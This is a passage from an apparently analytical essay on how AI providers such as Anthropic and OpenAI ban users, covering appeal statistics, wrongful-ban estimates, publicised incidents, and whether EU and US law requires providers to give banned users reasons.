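| Early 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, while overturns rose 25-fold.

Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans (last row), but that share leaves out any wrong bans that nobody appealed, so it may make its detector look more accurate than it is. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million were mistakes. That estimate depends on an assumption about unappealed bans, so it isn't a measured error rate either.

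The 0.37% leaves out wrongly banned users who gave up, missed the email, opened a new account or lost an appeal they should have won. The true rate could still be lower, because reviewers sometimes reinstate users whose bans were right. If 350,000 of the appeals came from rightly banned users and reviewers accepted 2% of them, 7,000 of the 42,000 overturns would be mistakes. Some users may also have appealed more than once. Automattic, which runs the blogging site Tumblr, classed 10% of the appeals it received from EU users in late 2025 as duplicates.

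The 1.2 million figure depends on the assumption that people who appeal resemble people who don't. They probably differ, because someone who has lost years of work has a strong reason to appeal, whereas the operator of a thousand fraudulent accounts may just open more. That would make the figure too high. But if reviewers reject many valid appeals, it could be too low.

The number of wrong bans equals the number of overturns divided by the product of two shares: the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and the share of those appeals that succeed. Anthropic doesn't know the first share, and outsiders don't know either share. The table shows some possibilities, assuming that every overturn corrected a mistake.

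| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Of those, users who win | Wrong bans implied | Share of all bans | Wrong bans that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 14.7% | 2.5% |

All three rows fit the published figures equally well but lead to quite different policies. With 1% of offenders using a reason to evade the detector, the earlier break-even calculation would justify giving reasons in the top row only if an extra evader did less than 0.3 times as much harm as a wrongful lockout. In the bottom row, the limit would be about 5 times as much.

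A random audit like the one described earlier would give a better estimate of the share of mistaken bans that appeals correct. If Anthropic checked 2,000 of the bans nobody appealed and found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be 1%, which implies about 110,000 mistakes among the 11 million unappealed bans. Appeals would then have corrected 42,000 of roughly 152,000 mistakes, or 28%. The company should also invite the sampled users to respond, so it doesn't rely on logs alone.

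### Bans that have nothing to do with misuse

Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason. In August 2025, it described its enforcement only in terms of the Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products (Anthropic, 2026). If it also started counting new kinds of ban then, the older and newer figures aren't comparable.

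Location bans can also be mistaken. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October people complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. These are the users' own claims. A Russian citizen who lives in Germany could use a rental contract to answer the suspicion that they live in Russia, and would have no misuse to disprove.

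Combining location and misuse appeals can hide a large difference in their success rates. Suppose 300,000 of the early 2026 appeals concerned location and 40,000 of them succeeded, while 98,000 concerned misuse and 2,000 succeeded. The totals would match Anthropic's, but the success rate would be 13% for location and 2% for misuse.

It isn't clear what caused the jump to 11.4 million. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February involved about 24,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the total. If most of the new bans had hit throwaway accounts, a smaller share of users would probably have appealed, but that share barely changed. Perhaps operators of fake accounts also appeal in bulk.

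### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data other than the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It doesn't list totals for bans, appeals or overturns.

OpenAI also reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services moderate their users. These reports cover only the EU and are hard to use for estimating error rates. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts each action on the same piece of content separately and includes warnings among suspensions. Dividing overturned decisions by "suspensions" would therefore understate the error rate for real suspensions.

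OpenAI wrote in the accuracy section of the previous edition, its *DSA Transparency Report*, that the violations behind a termination are typically found through manual review and that a human agent handles appeals. It reported a 42% improvement for one of its moderation models, but no error rate for terminations. Anthropic's European figures are also narrow, because its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai over eight months.

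Google doesn't appear to publish ban or appeal totals for its Gemini services. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer reports losing access to two Google coding tools over an unspecified breach of its terms. About a week after filing the official appeal form, the customer had heard nothing.

### June, October and November 2026

On 5 June, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Its status updates, preserved in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), began with a general message about access problems. About two hours later, the company wrote that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored access that day, found more affected accounts in the evening, and finished restoring access by the next morning. The updates don't give the cause or the number of accounts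 affected.

OpenAI corrected these suspensions as a group, without requiring each person to appeal. Appeal statistics would not include them, even though everyone involved agrees they were wrong.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026), an American living in the Baltics, describes a worse outcome from the same week. Madbaron appealed immediately after the ban, lost, and believed no human had looked at the case. Other users then got their accounts back without appealing. Support told Madbaron that it couldn't reopen an appeal once the company had sent a final decision.

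An OpenAI staff member first replied that the account probably needed an individual review. After seeing the case number, they wrote that the ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently by mistake. If the rest is correct, the June fault didn't cause Madbaron's ban. But Madbaron had no way to check, and the forum thread doesn't contain a reason for the ban. The rule on final decisions is a problem either way, because someone who appealed before the company discovered its own fault could lose on the evidence available at the time.

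The October case involved the security researcher known online as log4j, whose account OpenAI restored after 11 days. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉* (2026), the researcher had been reverse engineering their own 2025 Samsung television and had published the work two days before the ban. OpenAI closed the account on 23 October for "Cyber Abuse", along with about $500 in credit.

Three days later an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote publicly that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company was fixing the problem. On 3 November, OpenAI emailed log4j to apologise for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong. 新智元 describes a public row but no formal appeal, so the case is poor evidence that the appeal process works, and a hobbyist with no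 followers might still be locked out.

Users began reporting unexplained ChatGPT account closures on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), which labels the reports unverified, mentions a developer who lost years of saved chats. The complaints that 机器之心 collected involved resold and shared accounts, and often subscriptions from countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. It also reported that OpenAI had begun limiting the number of paid accounts per device and payment card around 2 November. If that pattern is accurate, many of the closures may have been correct under OpenAI's terms, though for account trading rather than dangerous requests.

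每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support account declined to discuss individual cases on a public forum and directed people to its usual appeal channels. The account gave no reasons for the bans and did not say how many accounts were banned. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), an article on a VPN review site, reports that some users said OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. One person who complained said they belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

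### Credit-report disputes

Credit reporting, unlike AI services, has an estimate of its error rate that doesn't depend on who complains. For a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 consumers check their files from the three big credit bureaus with a researcher's help. Roughly a quarter found a mistake that might affect their credit score. Researchers encouraged them to dispute it, and four in five of those who did got at least one file changed. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category as a result.

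Far fewer people dispute their files without such help. The CFPB reported in 2012 that the bureaus received about 8 million disputes a year, when they held files on more than 200 million adults. That rate of around 4% is close to the share of banned users who appeal to Anthropic. Mistakes can stay in a credit file for years, so a yearly rate isn't directly comparable with the study's result. Still, the low dispute rate didn't mean that few files were wrong.

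A changed file doesn't always prove that there was a mistake, since bureaus also delete accurate entries that they can't verify in time.

A 2015 FTC follow-up covered 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still thought something in their file was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. If banned AI users behave similarly, many closed appeals will belong to people who still think the provider made a mistake.

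Success rates also depend on how willing reviewers are to investigate. According to a CFPB report from January 2022, the three credit bureaus provided relief in under 2% of the complaints it covered in 2021, compared with nearly 25% in 2019. Credit files can't have improved that much in two years. The bureaus had stopped responding fully to many complaints they suspected came from third parties, such as credit-repair firms. An AI provider could do the same with appeals that seem to come from account resellers, and its overturn rate would fall without any improvement in its detector.

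### Appeals against online platforms

Social media companies and online marketplaces reverse their decisions on appeal much more often than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

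Reversal rates vary widely around the average. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog's analysis of the platforms' filings for late 2025, finds that TikTok reversed 46% of the complaints it decided, YouTube under 10%, and the fashion retailer SHEIN 94%. YouTube's low rate doesn't show that it makes the fewest mistakes. A company that rejects most appeals without much thought will also have a low rate, and a marketplace that removes listings automatically and restores them once the seller sends a document will have a very high one. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose the outcomes.

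Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives results from one of the largest tests of this option. The Centre, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services, overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. That figure includes complaints that a platform had left harmful posts online. The rate was 52% for removed posts and 35% for suspended accounts. These percentages don't measure platforms' overall error rates, because the people who appeal to an outside body are a small and determined group.

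The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but decided fewer than 150 on their merits, because the platforms usually didn't send the post that had triggered the suspension. Meta supplied the post in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, and it made 7,378 such decisions across all kinds of dispute.

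Default decisions distort the statistics: users won 88% of the Centre's decisions when defaults are counted as wins. Such decisions may help explain why Maynard finds that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of cases. A win may also change nothing, since the Centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms seldom confirm whether they have carried them out.

The process works better when the reviewer has the disputed content. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and the user took the case to the Centre in March 2025. TikTok sent the Centre the post in May. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike, which TikTok later confirmed it had done.

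### What makes an appeal work

Users need a reason they can answer. *Account deactivated after switching subscription plans* (2026) describes an OpenAI customer who sent in account and payment information after the company closed the account for violating its terms and usage policies. The customer had asked repeatedly which policy or activity was involved, whereas Log4j at least had the words "Cyber Abuse" to answer. Payment records might help if the problem was a disputed charge, but they would be useless if OpenAI suspected the customer of sharing the account.

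An appeal also needs a reviewer who won't just repeat the original decision. If a classifier mistook reverse engineering for an attack, running it again on the same conversation will usually produce the same mistake, and a person who reads only the classifier's summary may well defer to it. Credit disputes have the same weakness. The CFPB found in 2012 that credit bureaus resolved only about 15% of disputed items themselves and passed the rest to the lenders that had supplied the data, often without the documents the consumer had sent. The lender could then check the dispute against the same records that contained the mistake.

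Users can't easily tell whether their appeals were properly reviewed. In *Pro account deactivated early on June 21* (2026), a subscriber who got a standard rejection the same day suspected that no person had read the appeal. Madbaron suspected the same, but OpenAI staff said otherwise. A fast rejection is weak evidence that nobody read the appeal, since a reviewer can confirm obvious fraud in minutes. A reply that addressed the user's argument would be more convincing evidence of a proper review.

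A large company can afford human review on this scale. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, the work of roughly 70 full-time reviewers over six months. Difficult cases would take much longer, but many others could be quick, and a provider could spend more time on accounts with a long history or a paying organisation behind them.

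The user also has to be able to supply evidence. OpenAI may reassess a decision in light of additional information, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). But a ban can take the evidence away, and many of the people who complained in November had lost the chat history that recorded what they had been doing. A consultant accused of attacking a network, for example, would want to match the flagged requests to the dates in a client's contract. Anthropic lets banned consumer users export their data, which helps.

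Deadlines matter because the harm grows while the user waits. Log4j was locked out for 11 days, and the Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide. A freelancer who depends on an AI coding tool could lose a client in either period. The Centre rules for the user when the other side misses a deadline, which would be dangerous if the user were suspected of bioweapons work. A safer rule would send overdue appeals to a senior reviewer and, in low-risk cases, give the user a weaker model in the meantime.

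Appeals need limits too, or fraudsters will flood them. Maynard counts 1.5 million YouTube suspensions in half a year for manifestly unfounded complaints, and OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its process. A limit on repeat appeals is reasonable as long as new facts can reopen a case. A newly discovered fault in the provider's own system should count as a new fact, even after a supposedly final rejection.

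Finally, when an appeal succeeds, the provider should check whether the same error affected other users. Suppose one detection rule led to 2,000 bans, 70 of those users appealed and 42 won. Those 42 would be hard to notice among Anthropic's 42,000 overturns. But a 60% success rate, when about 10% is normal, strongly suggests that the rule is faulty. The provider should then recheck all the bans based on it, including the 1,930 that nobody appealed.

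## Do AI providers already owe users reasons?

European law already gives some restricted AI users a right to reasons, though lawyers disagree about which users have it. In the United States, users mostly have only what the provider has promised them.

### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

The duties in the DSA depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that its users provide and ask it to store. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a hosting service must send users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" if it restricts their content, payments, service or account because information they provided is illegal or breaks its terms.

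The statement must give the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied and why the user's information breaches that rule. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. The company must send it by the date of the restriction, with enough detail for the user to challenge the decision effectively. Helton's error message named a policy but didn't explain how a question about git hooks broke it, so it would probably not meet these requirements.

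Online platforms are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe.

An AI product can contain several of these services at once.

| Part of an AI service | Likely category | Statement of reasons? | Complaints system and outside body? |
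|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of chatbots that users have published | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Saved private chats and uploaded files | Hosting service, though a company could dispute this | Probably | No |
| Web search | Search engine, which may or may not be a kind of hosting | Unclear | No |
| Access to a model through the API | No obvious category | Unclear | No |

Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, reads the duty to give reasons broadly, to cover restrictions including blocking access to a service, slowing it down and shadow banning (hiding a user's posts from others without telling the user). On that reading, the duty applies to throttling an AI user. It probably also applies to quietly switching them to a weaker model, since that withdraws part of the service.

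The DSA's requirement to give users reasons has three exceptions, for spam ("deceptive high-volume commercial content"), for restrictions that national authorities have ordered, and for users whose contact details the company doesn't have. It has no general exception for security. US agencies have urged AI companies to secretly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, but a company that did this in the EU could be breaking the law if the DSA covers its service. The spam exception probably wouldn't apply, because distillers send requests in bulk but usually aren't advertising anything.

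However, the duty applies only if the company objects to information the user provided. It clearly covers a ban for a prompt asking for malware, but may not cover a ban for sharing an account or living in an unsupported country. Husovec thinks the DSA's definition of content moderation was meant to cover users' behaviour as well as their content, but that definition is wider than the list of restrictions that require reasons.

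### Which AI features are covered

AI companies initially decide for themselves which of their features the DSA covers. Anthropic states that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under it, but its overview doesn't list them. For 2024, OpenAI reported on ChatGPT only for account terminations over content and for particular features, such as shared conversations. Its report for 2025 lists ChatGPT as a covered service, along with ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users build and can publish), a developer forum and the video tool Sora. The list doesn't include Codex or the API, where many of the cybersecurity restrictions apply.

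On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This put it in the DSA's strictest tier, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is the first generative AI service in that tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

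ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does little for a banned user. It requires OpenAI to assess and reduce broad risks, such as harm to minors or elections, by January 2027. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the designation concerns the search function, and it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

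It isn't even clear that search engines must give reasons, because the DSA doesn't specify whether they are hosting services. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries and use them to personalise results. They also point out that lawmakers rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category. They consider ChatGPT a search engine with some features of a platform.

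The storage argument seems stronger for a chatbot than for a traditional search engine, because people return to saved chats and expect to find them, while few people expect a search engine to keep their queries for them. The case for calling ChatGPT a platform rests mainly on custom GPTs, which only some users publish. So a person banned over a private chat might be entitled to a statement of reasons but not to use the outside dispute body.

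A right to reasons also doesn't guarantee good ones. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined all 353 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days of a public EU database. The platforms complied only in part, and much of the data was inconsistent. X did worst, though the platforms may have improved since. They filed about 3.5 million statements a day in that period, while Anthropic banned roughly 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. AI providers could therefore hardly argue that they have too many cases to send notices, though making each notice accurate would be harder.

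### Automated decisions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, whether or not a chatbot is a hosting service. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

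This protects only individuals, so an organisation that loses its API access can't use it. One blocked prompt would hardly count as a serious effect, but losing the account that a freelancer uses to earn a living probably would.

If a human made the decision, the user may have no right to an explanation of its logic, but they can still demand a copy of their personal data. That should normally include the flags and strikes a provider has recorded against them, unless disclosure would harm the rights of others. This request might be the most practical tool a banned European user has, because it produces the record itself and doesn't require proof that the decision was automated.

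Companies often say that staff were involved, so it matters a lot what counts as a human decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank decided. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the bank would have to explain a score it knew little about, while the agency, which could explain the score, would not have to.

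If an outside firm checked users' identities for an AI provider and sent it fraud scores, and the provider banned almost everyone above a certain score, the firm might owe those users an explanation too.

### Trade secrets and a €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, said that the details were a trade secret and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

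An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get much more, including her own data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check the answers, the firm would also have had to list scores it calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The CJEU took a middle position. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the passage quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. A formula alone isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* adds that people must get enough information to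 exercise their rights effectively.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever a business secret was at risk, and the Court ruled that out. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, a law firm's commentary, emphasises that courts and regulators can obtain the secrets themselves. The procedure resembles the way judges read classified evidence in No Fly List cases, but the GDPR applies to private companies, so an AI provider would be bound by it whether or not it agreed.

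The Court's suggested explanation fits credit scoring better than misuse detection. Telling CK that she would have passed with a different address would do little harm, but telling a suspected attacker that two fewer flagged requests would have avoided the restriction would reveal the detector's threshold. An AI provider would do better to explain its procedure and principles, for instance that it counts flagged requests over a month, treats port scans as high-risk and sends accounts above a threshold to a reviewer. It could then list the flagged requests.

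### The Uber and Ola drivers

The argument that explanations help fraudsters came up in lawsuits against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola by drivers from Britain and Portugal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases in April 2023. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff made those decisions, but the appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to know the main factors and how much each had counted. The court also ordered Ola to disclose information about the fraud probability score it assigned to drivers.

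Both companies objected that more transparency would expose their trade secrets and weaken their defences against fraud. The court found that these concerns didn't outweigh the harm of losing work without an explanation, though it didn't require the companies to publish their algorithms. Later that year, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the ruling.

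Losing a livelihood over an accusation of fraud is much like being banned for misuse, and the drivers won even though some of them might have been guilty. An AI company could make a much stronger security argument about biological weapons than a ride-hailing company could about lost fares. But the Amsterdam ruling suggests that the AI company would have to make that argument about the particular detail it wants to withhold, and that a general warning about bad actors wouldn't be enough.

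### Two rulings against X

In October 2023, X, formerly Twitter, restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, without telling him. Mekić sued without a lawyer under the EU small claims procedure (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the DSA requires reasons only for restrictions on particular posts, and that this one covered the whole account. It also said it had notified him three times.

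The court rejected both arguments. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) writes that, to his knowledge, this was the first decision on shadow banning and the duty to state reasons, and the first to award damages under the DSA.

X had imposed the restriction automatically while trying to stop the spread of child sexual abuse material. That aim is at least as serious as most of the reasons AI companies give for restricting users, but the court didn't accept it as a justification. According to *Shadowbanned on X*, a case note, the court also held that a term letting X suspend paid services for any reason and without notice was unfair to consumers, so X couldn't rely on it. A European who pays for a chatbot subscription could use the same argument against a similar term, without having to show that the DSA covers chatbots.

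A day earlier, the same court had ruled for Mekić in a separate GDPR case (Rechtbank Amsterdam 2024, in Dutch). Pinsent Masons reports that X had to explain the factors behind the automated decision, its "reputation scores" and labels, and Guano, an internal system that records every moderation action on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it didn't comply, and it sent Mekić some information that August. Guano seems much like the running record of strikes that OpenAI keeps on accounts.

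A Belgian court in Ghent similarly found that Meta had breached the GDPR by failing to tell a shadow-banned user that software was making decisions, how it worked and what the consequences were, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

These rulings come from a few courts, and none concerns an AI model. Together they make it risky for a provider to restrict European users, especially paying ones, without telling them. They give users less help in getting an informative notice, since a company can truthfully cite a policy and mention a human reviewer, and a user who thinks that isn't enough has to go to court.

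### The AI Act and business customers

The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act almost certainly doesn't cover users whom AI providers restrict as misuse risks. Article 86 gives people a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the role an AI system played in certain decisions with serious effects on them, but it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. Software that detects misuse of a chatbot isn't on the list, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone much of the high-risk regime, but a delay would make little difference to banned AI users.

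Since 2020, the platform-to-business regulation has protected companies that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. A marketplace that restricts a seller must provide "a statement of reasons for that decision on a durable medium", as quoted by Husovec. If it closes the seller's account, it generally has to give 30 days' notice. The regulation applies to services that connect businesses with consumers, so a developer who sells a custom chatbot through a provider's store might qualify, while one who buys API access to build a separate product is just the provider's customer. In the same month as the AI Act proposal, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation to simplify digital law, which makes it an uncertain basis for AI users' rights.

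This leaves businesses in a weak position, because the GDPR protects only individuals and it is unclear whether the DSA applies to the API. If the tutoring company with 10,000 students lost access over one student's requests, it would have to rely mainly on its contract.

### What US law requires

No general U.S. federal law requires an online service to explain a ban. The credit laws don't apply to a ban based on the provider's own logs, because it involves neither credit nor a consumer report.

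An AI provider could owe a user notice if it restricts them because of an outside report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information from companies that regularly compile facts about people, such as their character or general reputation, for others to use in deciding whether to do business with them. Those decisions include whether an existing customer still meets the terms of an account. Suppose a provider asks a risk-scoring firm about a user, learns that three payment companies have linked the person to fraud, and closes the account. The law might well apply, and the provider would then owe the user the same notice as a lender that relies on a credit report.

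A simple identity check is less likely to qualify. Anthropic uses a company called Persona to compare a person's government ID with a selfie, and says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it uses the results only to confirm who someone is. That comparison reveals little about a person's character. A shared list of banned users would come closer to qualifying.

Otherwise, American users depend on what providers promise. Anthropic's page lists the same few grounds for a ban after an identity check as for other bans, plus being under 18. A user can appeal, and the company's safeguards team "can further investigate". OpenAI wrote in its 2024 European report that it "generally" lets people appeal when it terminates their accounts. In these passages, neither company promises a specific reason or a deadline.

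Federal law also gives companies some reason to be vague. The FTC can take action against deceptive promises, so a provider that guaranteed human review of every appeal but let software reject most of them would risk legal trouble. A provider that promised nothing would face less risk, even if it treated its users no better.

### The free-speech objection

A US law that required AI providers to give reasons would face a constitutional challenge, as similar laws for social media have. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that, among other things, required large platforms to explain to users why they had removed their content. Florida's law required a "thorough rationale" within seven days. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued both states. It argued that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about what to publish, and that having to justify each one would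 discourage platforms from making them.

The federal appeals courts disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's explanation rule as too burdensome, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas version, partly because the platforms already ran similar systems.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered. A majority agreed that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. It told the lower courts to ask whether the laws' explanation requirements unduly burden that expression. The decision gives companies a strong argument against some mandatory explanations but does not settle whether requiring them is lawful.

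An AI provider could argue that a refusal is a choice about what its model will say. This argument would be most convincing for a single declined request. It would be much weaker if the provider closed an account because of shared payment details, since that wouldn't be a judgement about anyone's speech.

The burden is also smaller than it was for YouTube's comments. Anthropic's API already attaches a category and a sentence to most refusals, and the company bans millions of accounts, not billions. US courts tend to be lenient about rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their own services, as long as the rules aren't too onerous. A notice stating that an account sent 14 requests for password-stealing code in March would be that kind of disclosure. A law that made the provider defend its view of which security research is dangerous would be closer to forcing it to argue a position.

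### Due process without a government

The case for giving users reasons rests on more than existing law. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that software was undermining the protections people have against government agencies. An agency normally has to tell people why it is cutting off their benefits and give them a chance to respond. When a program made the decision, possibly no one knew why, and programmers could change the rules by accident. In Colorado they had coded more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

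Citron proposed two practical remedies that an AI provider could adopt. Systems would keep a record of the rules they applied in each case, and officials who relied on a computer's decision would have to explain why they did.

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended the argument to private scores that affect access to credit, jobs and housing. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems, and people to be able to see and challenge the information used against them. They also suggested letting consumers test how changes would affect their scores. That could help a borrower plan, but in misuse detection it would let attackers test variations until one evaded detection.

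Companies can reply that due process constrains governments because people can't choose another government. Someone dissatisfied with Anthropic can open an account with OpenAI or Google the same day. Under freedom of contract, a business can normally decline a customer without explaining itself, just as the customer can leave without explaining. Rules requiring reasons and appeals would also cost money. At $50 an hour for human reviewers, the 66,000 hours of review estimated earlier for Anthropic's appeals would cost about $3.3 million every six months. Large companies could easily afford that, but a start-up with the same share of abusive users and little revenue might ban people more quickly or avoid risky subjects.

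The reply that users can switch providers is strongest for people who use a chatbot casually. It is weaker for a developer who has built a product around one company's model, or for a security researcher who has spent weeks getting through a trusted access scheme and would have to apply again elsewhere. If the companies' classifiers make similar mistakes, someone could be banned everywhere for the same legitimate work and have no alternative.

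No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, compares access to AI with access to libraries and schools. It began after Anthropic banned one organiser's father, a paying subscriber in California. According to the campaign, the notice mentioned suspicious signals and the Usage Policy but no particular conduct. The father sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks without hearing from a person, then received a rejection citing "a violation of our Usage Policy". This is one family's account, and Anthropic may have had good grounds that it didn't share. The library comparison also goes too far, because public libraries don't have to worry that a small share of borrowers are using them to run fraud operations.

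The campaign is asking for much less than a right to use the service, though, which weakens the freedom-of-contract objection. US lenders have to explain refusals but can still turn down anyone who doesn't meet their standards, as long as they don't discriminate. A duty to explain mostly limits a company's freedom to act for reasons it would rather not state.

### Bans after a passport check

Complaints from Russian passport holders in October 2026 show why such a reason can matter. One man wrote on Reddit that he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic supports Claude there, and he paid for it, but he said Anthropic suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his passport for an identity check. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Meduza also reports that the bans affected people living outside Russia without a residence permit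 elsewhere.

None of this proves nationality was the cause. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence for it, and Anthropic hadn't commented on the complaints. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not by citizenship. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also unsupported. People who passed without trouble had no reason to post about it.

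Several explanations fit the reports. Anthropic might ban people for being Russian citizens. It might assume that people live in the country that issued their passport unless they show otherwise, which would explain why residence permits seemed to matter. It might have already suspected users because of logins through Russia and taken the passport as confirmation. Or sanctions rules might have required it to act. The man in New Zealand could show his visa if Anthropic had assumed he lived in Russia, or account for the logins if those had raised suspicion. If he was banned for his citizenship, no evidence would help him get the account back, but he would know that he had a discrimination complaint. New Zealand's Human Rights Act generally bars businesses from refusing services because of nationality, though enforcing it against an American company could be difficult.

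The notice that one user in Georgia published doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. It refers to "a large number of signals" that violated the Usage Policy and were "reviewed by our team to confirm the system's findings". If the notice is authentic and the problem was where the user lived, Anthropic cited the wrong rule, since it has a separate policy on supported regions. The user would then have spent the appeal denying misuse that nobody had found. If the DSA applies, the company would have to cite the correct rule and explain how the user broke it. The mention of human review also matters legally, because a genuine review, but not a symbolic one, would take the ban outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

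A provider's records of its reasons can reveal patterns that an individual notice can't. Suppose Anthropic had checked 2,040 people living in New Zealand and banned 30 of the 40 with Russian passports, but only 20 of the other 2,000. The difference between ban rates of 75% and 1% would be suspicious, but the rates alone wouldn't show what caused it. If the files for nearly all of the 30 recorded a recent login from inside Russia, the company would have a good answer to a charge of discrimination. If the files listed "unsupported location" as the reason and the logs showed only New Zealand addresses, the company would have been treating the passport as proof of where people lived. An auditor could check this without learning anything about how Anthropic detects malware or distillation.

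## What would a workable notice say?

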